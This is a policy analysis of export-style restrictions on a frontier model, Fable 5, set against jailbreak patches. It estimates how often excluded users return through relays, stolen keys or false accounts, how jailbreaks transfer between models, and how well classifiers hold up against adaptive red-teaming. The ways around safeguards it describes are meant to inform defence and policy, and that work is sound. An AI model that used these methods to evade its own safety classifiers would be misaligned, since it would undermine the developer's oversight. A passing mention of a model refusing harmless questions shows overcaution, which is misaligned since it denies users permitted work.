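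However, an attacker who gets a poor model can try another relay, and can often tell the difference easily by checking whether the code works. With three independent tries, the chance of finding the real model at least once is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and r falls to about 0.25. If the relays share a supplier, the tries would be less independent and r would be somewhat higher.

Using a relay has other drawbacks for a criminal. The operator can read every request, including the name of the target and any stolen code. One relay in the study by Wu and colleagues disabled three of the researchers' access keys after a model refused harmless questions on safety grounds. The operator gave no known explanation, but a relay has reason to drop a customer who might get its accounts banned.

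### A few hundred requests

Distillation is easier to spot than most misuse of a model. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar requests that come from many accounts and target a few valuable abilities. A single prompt asking for help with data analysis is harmless, but if variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably using the answers to train another model.

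Someone with a jailbreak may need far fewer requests than a distillation campaign. Suppose an attacker can find and exploit a flaw with 300 requests. That is less than half the average of about 670 exchanges per account in the campaigns Anthropic reported. MiniMax's campaign was more than 40,000 times as large as this attacker's. A detector based on volume could catch every distillation campaign and still miss the attacker, particularly if a relay mixes the requests with those of thousands of other customers.

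Anthropic's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often it would notice a returning jailbreak user. A developer would have to recognise that user from the content of their requests, using its safety classifiers and other monitoring.

If a relay honestly passes its customers' requests on to Anthropic, the same classifiers still check them, so a patch works on those customers without Anthropic having to find them. A ban mostly hurts the relay, which loses one of its accounts, while the customer may notice nothing.

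### Stolen keys

An attacker can also use a real customer's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the members collected customers' login credentials that were exposed publicly online and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for producing forbidden material such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft also says in its amended complaint that one defendant controlled stolen access keys.

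No identity check on new customers would have prevented this, because the thief used the credentials of a genuine customer who had already passed whatever checks Microsoft applied. A nationality rule would fail for the same reason, since someone using a key stolen from an American company appears to be American.

Storm-2139 also sold a jailbreak and access together. Microsoft says the network had users in countries including the United States and the United Kingdom, where people could buy the ordinary service legally. Those users presumably paid for the missing safeguards. A rule against foreigners would not have covered the Americans among them, which lowers c as well as r.

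A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. According to Microsoft, this disrupted the operation, and some members blamed each other in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. The company doesn't say how many of the network's customers found another supplier. Even so, the case shows that going after sellers is a way to raise r without asking honest users for more documents.

### What a false account costs

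Many websites ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone by text message. Vendors with thousands of phone numbers sell these codes to people who want false accounts. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In Australia it was $3.24 and in Japan $4.93.

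A relay could verify 20,000 accounts, about as many as the network in Anthropic's report had, for $5,200 at the American price or $98,600 at the Japanese price. The researchers' attempts to set up false Facebook accounts in the United States succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Even if the less reliable vendor charged for every failure, 20,000 working American accounts would cost about $25,000. A jailbreak user who needs only one account would pay a dollar or two.

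These prices are averages over hundreds of websites. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI, but the averages are a poor guide to the cost of getting a working account there. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that new ChatGPT users no longer need to verify a phone, and that developers need to do it only for their first API key. A relay also has to get past payment checks and replace the accounts it loses. There seems to be no comparable price index for the photo ID and live selfie that Anthropic requires for its cyber programme.

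Price differences between countries suggest that stricter rules can make false accounts more expensive. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to laws requiring photo ID. But a strict rule in one country has little effect if users can verify an account with a number from another. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

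A developer faces a similar problem when it tightens the rules for one type of account but not another. It has to close the cheapest route to access, and then the next cheapest, to raise the price for a determined buyer.

### Two blocks from 2023

Two studies of ChatGPT's first months looked at what honest users did when they couldn't get access legally. Both are dated, because the checks were weaker then and the models much less capable, but nothing since has come as close to measuring r for a whole population.

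Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how many scientists used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI blocked it, mainly China. They trained a program to recognise the model's writing style, including its frequent use of words like "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of about 340,000 scientific papers posted online before publication. By August 2023, about 22% of papers from China showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11% of papers from countries with legal access.

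The block is very unlikely to have made ChatGPT more popular. Demand in China was probably higher to begin with, because scientists who write in a foreign language have more use for a program that polishes their English. To allow for this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Among these countries, legal access made no measurable difference to ChatGPT use in the first ten weeks after its launch. Over the full period, use was about two percentage points higher in the blocked countries.

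Estimating r from these figures requires guessing what share of papers would have shown signs of ChatGPT without the block. If the share would still have been 22%, r was 0. If r was 0.5, the share would have been about 44%, four times the rate in countries with legal access. That seems unlikely, and the comparison within Asia shows no sign of it.

Bao and colleagues could not observe ChatGPT use directly, so they inferred it from word choice. Scientists in permitted countries may have used it more for tasks that leave no trace in an abstract. Other models may account for the style of some later papers, although the first widely available Chinese model came out only at the end of August 2023. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around a block, or more eager to, though hackers are probably at least as good at it.

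The other study concerns Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks from 31 March 2023. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked the output of Italian programmers on GitHub. According to Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It*, output dropped by about 50% for two business days and then returned to normal. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped the day after the ban. Some of the programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, so the recovery doesn't prove that they all got around the ban.

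Italy's experience suggests that r can start high and fall within days. MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and Qian's finding that new relays appear within hours also suggest this. This matters when access is restricted to buy time. If officials bar only some users while engineers spend 18 days building a patch, most of the delay among determined users may be over by the end of the first week.

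Withdrawing the model completely avoids this problem. A relay can only resell access that its own accounts have, so no relay could sell the real Fable 5 while it was offline for everyone.

### Have stricter checks reduced resale?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often excluded users return through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic announced tighter verification in February 2026 but hasn't said how the number of fraudulent accounts changed afterwards. OpenAI stepped up its blocking of unsupported countries in July 2024, and there seems to be no before-and-after study of that either.

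The indirect evidence is discouraging. Qian found Claude selling at a tenth of its official price in August, after Anthropic had tightened its checks. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a rapidly expanding market. Neither report shows that the checks failed, because demand for Claude was also growing, and the market might have grown faster without the checks. The low price may also mean that more sellers are selling fakes.

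Four services in the study by Zhang and colleagues closed, but this also doesn't settle whether excluded users return. The researchers don't know why the services closed, and customers could move to another one.

A proper test would record the prices of many relays every week and use fingerprinting to check which still delivered the real model. If a new identity check worked, either the price of genuine access or the share of relays delivering a fake should rise. Comparing Claude with a model whose developer had changed nothing would help separate the effect of the check from general growth in demand. The Cambridge researchers already collect prices for text-message codes in a similar way.

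### A rough value for r

The evidence doesn't support a single number, so the table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for different users and restrictions a few weeks after the rule takes effect.

| Restriction | Excluded user | Likely way back | Rough value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional or national block on a public model | A well-funded laboratory or intelligence service | Relays with thousands of accounts | Close to 0 |
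| The same | A determined criminal | A relay, a false account or a stolen key | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| The same | Someone who is merely curious | A relay, if the person bothers to look | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Access only for a few hundred vetted organisations | Anyone outside them | An insider or a stolen account | Above 0.9 |
| Complete withdrawal | Everyone | None, unless someone steals the weights | Close to 1 |

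The value for curious users is the least certain. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that bans discourage casual users more than committed ones. The scientists in their study don't seem to have been discouraged much, but they had a strong professional reason to persist.

The value of r is high for vetted organisations because there are few accounts. A relay can hide among millions of ordinary customers, but a few hundred organisations are easy to watch, and each could lose its contract and reputation. The group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April shows that r was still below 1. Because r is an average, it also doesn't capture differences in how much harm each user could do. With a model that powerful, one capable attacker who gained access could do more harm than a thousand curious people using a relay.

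The row for determined criminals is the most relevant to a nationality rule on a model like Fable 5. With r at 0.25 and c at 0.7, as in the earlier example, the restriction stops 17.5% of the misuse. A patch would do better if it stopped more than that after attackers had adapted. Against a foreign intelligence service, the restriction would probably stop even less.

Officials could replace these guesses with data the next time they restrict a model without withdrawing it. Testers at CAISI could buy access from a sample of relays on the first day and every few days after that, and count how many still supplied the real model. Wu and colleagues needed only ordinary accounts and harmless questions for their tests.

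## Do the same jailbreak and capability exist in models left open?

If another model gives the same help, an attacker shut out of Fable 5 can easily switch to it instead of looking for a relay. The restriction then prevents little harm, however well it keeps people out. In the earlier sum, e is the share of the harm that would happen anyway.

The value of e depends on whether an attacker can get the same help from another model by any method. Checking whether the jailbreak works on other models is not enough to estimate it. The technique might defeat every safeguard on a small model from 2024 and still get the attacker nothing, because the model can't write a working exploit. A strong model that never refuses gives dangerous help without any jailbreak.

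Transfer, the success on one model of a jailbreak found on another, matters mainly because an attacker can experiment on a model that is open to everyone, then use on the restricted one only the techniques that worked. Suppose it takes 1,000 failed attempts to find a technique and then 300 requests to carry out the attack. An attacker who does everything on the restricted model has to send all 1,300 requests through a relay or a stolen account, and the failed attempts are the most likely to set off a classifier and get the account banned. An attacker who prepares elsewhere sends the restricted model little more than 300. If jailbreaks transfer well, r is lower, because the attacker needs only brief access, which is easier to get and harder to notice.

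### Similar models, similar weak points

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest 140 times the size of the smallest. They applied 33 published jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a fully helpful reply). A jailbreak's "strength" on a model is its average score over the ten answers. Its "success" is the highest of the ten scores, because an attacker can keep asking and needs only one helpful answer.

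The researchers also measured how alike two models are. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, and prompts that it processes in similar ways get similar numbers. The researchers gave all the models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. If a question about bread is next to one about pizza dough in both models, that pair is shared. The similarity score is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of pairs found in at least one of the two models.

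A jailbreak's strength on one model helped predict its success on another, and more accurately when the models were more alike. The prediction was never poor for the most similar pairs, and the pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so an unusual model isn't necessarily safe from jailbreaks found on other models. Distillation can make two models more alike, which helps jailbreaks transfer between them, so campaigns like those Anthropic reported could also help attackers prepare jailbreaks.

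A jailbreak that works on one model often fails on others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that the most transferable method it tested succeeded on other models only about 43% of the time on average.

### Training the same model twice

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same jailbreaks would still work if a developer trained the same model again from scratch.

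Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining it learns from a huge body of text, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Both stages are partly random. For example, pretraining starts from random weights, and the model sees its training examples in a random order.

The researchers started with 75 one-billion-parameter models that another group had pretrained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection differed only in the random choices made during pretraining. The researchers post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They gave each of these models 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, collecting about 9.6 million answers, and recorded how often each prompt got past each model's refusals.

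The table compares pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts that break one model most often also break the other most often, after allowing for the noise in a sample of 20 answers. The study compared 91 templates, which are fixed texts that an attacker can wrap around many different requests.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Best template on one is also best on the other | Effect that one model's most effective tenth of prompts keeps on the other |
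|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs | 99% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs | 93% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | — | 92% |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from repeating the pretraining. Changing the data as well makes little further difference. The researchers reran one model's pretraining with the same starting weights and text order, so that only the hardware and software could cause differences. The correlation with the original was still only about 0.84.

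The last two columns show that the best template changes in nearly three-quarters of pairs, yet the most effective prompts keep 93% of their effect. Both can be true because when several templates are nearly as good as each other, small differences between models change which one ranks first, but the group stays effective. Suppose three templates work 80%, 78% and 76% of the time on one model and 75%, 79% and 77% on another. The best template on the first model is the worst on the second, but the average falls only from 78% to 77%.

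Near-ties don't explain all the reversals in which jailbreak template works better. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a separately pretrained model, compared with about 2% of the time on a model from the same run. Prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on a separately pretrained one only 61% of the time. An attacker who relies on a single prompt may therefore find that it fails on the restricted model, while an attacker with a varied collection is affected much less.

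All the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to comply with harmful requests that used the strongest jailbreak templates, which makes any two of them look alike. When Chang and colleagues controlled for the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request, the models from separate runs looked much less similar. The runs differed mostly in which templates worked with which requests.

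These results probably overstate how well a jailbreak would carry over between different companies' models, such as from a Chinese open-weight model to Fable 5. All 150 models had the same design and safety training, whereas rival companies' models differ in both. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with different safety data, and separate pretraining runs again gave different results, but both models in each comparison still had the same safety training. The models also had only one billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. The study measured only whether a model refused, not whether its answer was useful, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. It counted 53% of answers as compliance, while a check against human labels suggested about 28%.

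None of the models had separate classifiers either. Fable 5's first classifier reads the model's internal signals, and attackers can't download it to practise on. Angell and colleagues favour this kind of safeguard because developers can update it without retraining the model.

0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports how many jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on three Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, which has strong classifiers. The June order cut the testing of Fable 5 short, and 0DIN expected that number to rise, so some of the drop reflects a lack of time. Even so, 11 existing techniques worked on the first day. The count doesn't measure what an attacker could do with each one, but it does show that preparation on other models can help an attacker.

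### The Amazon findings on other models

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that after Anthropic learned on 12 June that export controls were coming, it told officials that people could get the same result from other models. Anthropic published its evidence 18 days later. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

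Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its announcement gives no success rates or costs. Success rates matter because a model that needs fifty tries is a poorer substitute than one that needs two. But others made similar claims. According to CyberScoop, the security experts' open letter listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi as models that could reproduce the findings. Moussouris, who unlike most of the signatories had read the Amazon report, wrote for Luta Security that other frontier models would find the same bugs, and officials have published nothing that contradicts her.

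They may even have had some of the evidence. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers had given the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model, so their report probably allowed at least one comparison with a model the order did not cover.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on Anthropic's list because anyone can download it. A government could in principle restrict Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as well, but it can't take back copies of an open-weight model. Even Fable 5 included a substitute, because Opus 4.8 answers most of its blocked requests and could find the flaws described in the report. Unless Opus 4.8 also refused, a user whose request was blocked might have got much the same help.

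So e was close to 1 for this jailbreak. The earlier example of a withdrawal assumed an expected harm of 100 a day and legitimate use worth 30 a day. If e is 0.95, taking the model offline prevents 5 a day in harm and loses 30 in legitimate use. Patching the jailbreak would also prevent at most 5 a day.

The same tests don't cover a jailbreak that unlocks abilities only Mythos has. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers were trying to get the underlying Mythos model to find vulnerabilities, but they found no new ones in real code. On the known and planted flaws they used, Haiku 4.5 and Mythos 5 can look equally good. A technique that got Fable 5 to break into a well-defended browser would have a very different e, even if it used almost the same words.

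A single jailbreak can also unlock both easy tasks and hard ones that need Mythos's skill. In that case, e is the average for the two kinds of task, weighted by harm. Suppose that 95% of the harm from easy tasks would occur anyway through other models, but only 10% of the harm from hard tasks would. If easy tasks account for four-fifths of the total harm, e is 0.78 and a perfect remedy prevents 22% of the harm. If hard tasks account for four-fifths, e is 0.27 and the remedy prevents 73%. An official can't tell from Anthropic's tests of one narrow technique which of these cases the next jailbreak will be.

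### Where Mythos was ahead in June

The day before the order, the research group Epoch AI had looked at how unusual the Mythos models were. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, and the two abilities had different substitutes.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had claimed the two models were equal, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests.

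Mythos's lead in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public in May was 262% above the 2025 average. This may reflect heavy use rather than greater ability, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

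So in June e was probably high for a jailbreak that let people search for flaws, and much lower for one that let them write difficult exploits. It was still above zero for exploits because an attacker could also jailbreak GPT-5.5, for which AISI had found a universal technique in six hours. Transfer does affect e in this case. If a technique found on Fable 5 also works on GPT-5.5, an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can still use a somewhat less capable but still very capable model.

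### How close open-weight models are

For an attacker, an open-weight model is a more dependable substitute than a rival company's jailbroken model. The developer can't patch the copy on the attacker's server, cut off access to it or read the requests. The remaining safeguards are mostly refusals, which people with the weights can often remove.

Many attackers don't need a jailbreak. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave a set of hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A jailbreak of Fable 5 helps an attacker only if it provides more than a model like this does without one.

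AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July how far leading open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack in one range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the ranges as one released seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

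AISI warned that this didn't predict how soon open models would match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The next test suggested that they hadn't caught up yet. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Moonshot's new model in late July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one run out of ten. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5.

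The difference was greater in exploit writing. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The testers had switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the exploits.

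In the summer, a jailbreak that exposed all of Fable 5's abilities would still have given attackers capabilities that no downloadable model had, though this was less true four months later.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October) ranks the newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Fixes for Firefox security flaws can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who studies a fix may be able to work out the flaw. At the end of the month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than breaking into a browser through a flaw that nobody knows about, but well beyond the single demonstration in the Amazon report.

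Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Barry's estimate and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which have stronger defences than the earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range.

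| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| Combined index (Barry, October) | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months before | 6 to 7 months |
| New cyber ranges (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

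The lag in the last row depends on whether it is measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch in October or to the release of its weights in November. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. The models that anyone can download still became much more skilled, because the closed models they trail had improved sharply in the spring.

Kimi K3.1 Pro improved quickly for a model built on an old base. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and three months earlier Kimi K3 had been far behind the best American models. The company also said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The July and December tests used different ranges, so comparing their results doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement, but officials evidently can't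 assume that a substitute will stay weak for long.

The match with Mythos 5 is limited evidence because it comes from only three ranges, and simulated networks are simpler than real ones. AISI's earlier ranges had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test also measured whole attacks on networks, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up at writing exploits for a program like Chrome, where Kimi K3 did worst.

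### A lead of about five months

An article in Lawfare argues that open-weight models have progressed so far that it is too late to limit offensive AI to benign users. It agrees with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that organisations need to prepare instead. This is right for abilities that anyone can already download, which neither patches nor restrictions can contain. But a closed model that is several months ahead has abilities that people can't yet get elsewhere, and a patch or restriction can limit misuse of those abilities for a while.

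Suppose a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had appeared at its launch in June, with an expected harm of 100 units a day. Suppose also that e, the share of that harm that would happen anyway through open models, was 0.1 until the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, and 0.9 afterwards. A perfect remedy would prevent 90 units a day for the first five months, or about 13,500, and 10 a day for the next seven, or about 2,100. About 87% of the first year's benefit would therefore come in the first five months. Only the dates are real, but the benefit would also come mostly at the start for any jailbreak that unlocks a temporary lead over open models. In this example, a remedy that takes three months to arrive misses more than half of the first year's benefit, and a restriction still in force after a year prevents little harm and mostly burdens users.

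AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools without safeguards. An open-weight model caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges after roughly 150 days. The June order took Mythos 5 away from these defenders for at least two weeks of that time, and for longer if they were outside the approved US organisations. A restriction that leaves defenders their access, as Commerce's letter of 26 June began to do, lets them use more of that time to prepare.

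The value of e also varies between attackers. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most criminals would have to pay a company to run it for them. That company might keep records or close their accounts. A foreign intelligence service can run the model on its own machines, where nobody else sees what it asks, so e is probably higher than average for it. For the well-funded laboratories that used relays, r was already close to 0. A nationality rule does least against the users targeted by the regulation behind the June order, unless the restricted model can do something that no downloadable model can.

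Closed models have also improved. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. By December, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given attackers little they couldn't get from Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least on networks like those in AISI's tests. The same jailbreak of Fable 5.2 might still unlock abilities not available in any downloadable model.

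## How long does a patch hold?

A closed model's lead over downloadable ones lasts only a few months, so a patch can be worthwhile without holding forever. Either the patch has to hold for as long as the model offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere, or the developer has to replace the patch as fast as attackers get around it. The share of misuse the patch stops after attackers have changed their methods is p.

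### From a reported bypass to a new classifier

A developer that learns of a jailbreak first collects examples of it working. A classifier trained on only a handful of examples might learn to block only those exact words, so the developer generates many variants, usually with another language model. It retrains the classifier on them together with harmless requests that look similar. It then chooses how suspicious a request must be to be blocked, and tests the result on harmful and harmless requests kept out of the training.

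To patch the library chatbot against the jailbreak that asks about the butler, the staff would train a classifier on versions of the question that ask about the gardener and the widow, in several languages and with spelling mistakes. They would also need to include innocent questions about butlers, or the classifier might block a reader who only wants to know what a butler's duties were in 1920. If they tested the classifier on the same questions they trained it on, it would seem to work better than it does.

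Anthropic trained the first classifiers on Fable 5 in much the same way. According to its system card, the company gave extra weight to long tasks that an agent carries out over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible.

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which it blocks. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. With invented but plausible numbers, the choice might look like this:

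| Threshold | Attacks stopped, out of 100 | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 95 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 30,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks about 270 more innocent requests for each extra attack it stops. Lowering it again to 0.5 blocks 6,250 more for each extra attack stopped. Retraining can stop more attacks without blocking more innocent requests if the new examples help the classifier tell the two apart more accurately.

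At the lowest threshold, more than 99% of blocked requests are innocent, so suspending every blocked user would mostly punish honest customers. This is a good reason for a developer to pass blocked requests to a weaker model instead.

### The cost of the June patch

The bypass in the Amazon report was hard to patch cleanly because a request to repair code looks like ordinary work. Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model might still answer, but without enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 as before.

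Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with what a US official told Axios, that CAISI and the NSA had found an earlier set of changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one gap. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its tests, so it isn't clear how hard its researchers tried to get around the new classifier.

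Anthropic hasn't said how many more innocent coding and debugging requests the new classifier flags. After the relaunch, Anthropic listed debugging and the repair of simple or already known flaws as benign uses that the classifiers are not supposed to block. The patch therefore stops some work that the company meant to allow.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended this sort of drawback when the model launched and about 5% of sessions were falling back to Opus. He argued that the practical alternative was using Opus for everything, not a Fable that never fell back. That is a good defence of strict safeguards for the average user, but a weaker one for a security team, whose work the classifiers are most likely to block. If half of a team's sessions fall back, it gets Opus in those sessions despite having paid for Fable.

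In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5 had. Some of the improvement may come from letting everyone search source code for flaws, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

### Why 99% is not p

A classifier can block nearly every attempt in a test and still fail against someone who tries to evade it. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing against Chrome, the original safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, also over 99%. Those attempts weren't designed to evade the safeguards, but Amazon's researchers set out to evade them and succeeded within two days of the launch. The safeguards also took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, so the model had often done some of the work by then.

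To get from 99% to p, let b be the share of attempts with the old technique that the patch blocks, w the share of blocked attackers who look for another technique, and f the share of those who find one. Then

p = b × (1 − w × f).

If b = 0.99, w = 0.5 and f = 0.4, p is 0.79. Raising b to 0.999 increases p by less than 0.01, but doubling f to 0.8 lowers p to 0.59. Once a patch works this well on the known technique, blocking that technique more reliably hardly changes p. Its value then depends almost entirely on how easily attackers find another technique.

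The remaining 1% would be hard to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 100 attempts to get one answer and about 1,000 for an attack that needs ten answers. Anyone reviewing the traffic should notice so many blocked requests from one account.

### How skilled testers have done

Published tests give some idea of f, though they measure effort in different ways and against different models.

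| Test in 2026 | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Classifiers with the two-step design | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| AISI, April | GPT-5.5 | Six hours | A universal jailbreak |
| Public bounty, to 5 June | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
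| AISI, June | Fable 5 at launch | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | 11 possible breaks |

The January tests and the bounty both averaged between 30 and 40 seconds per attempt, so many of the attempts were probably quick variations or automated, which makes the large totals less impressive. However, the bounty's rules were generous. According to Anthropic's system card, participants could write the model's standing instructions and get help from other AI models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reported the bounty's results as part of the evidence for Fable 5, but participants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Only participants in a separate private competition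 attacked Fable 5.

AISI's testers got further in much less time. Their jailbreak of Fable 5 sometimes let an agent take several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it through a complete long task. When the model launched, they were still changing the attack in ways that might achieve this. They warned against using their times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with another model's, because they had worked in a compressed period and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore don't show how much stronger Fable 5 was, although they do show that a few experts can matter more than a hundred thousand tries by a crowd.

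Anthropic tested its newer safeguards with an automated attacker. SC Media reports that the attacker had 400 turns to complete a hacking task and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8. The newer safeguards stopped about nine-tenths of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.8, even though the attacker kept adapting. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had seen no success on harder ones against its production system. On the other hand, an automated attacker is probably less inventive than AISI's staff.

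Almost all of this testing came before the June patch. Trajectory Labs tested a later model with updated safeguards, but most of the possible jailbreaks it found relied on splitting a task into parts, which a patch for one particular wording would not stop. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how long the June classifier kept attackers out.

### What a patch teaches a classifier

Developers attack their own models to try to find weaknesses before others do. MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI system that attacks other models so that the company can train new ones to resist those attacks and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher quoted in the article, objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no such list is complete.

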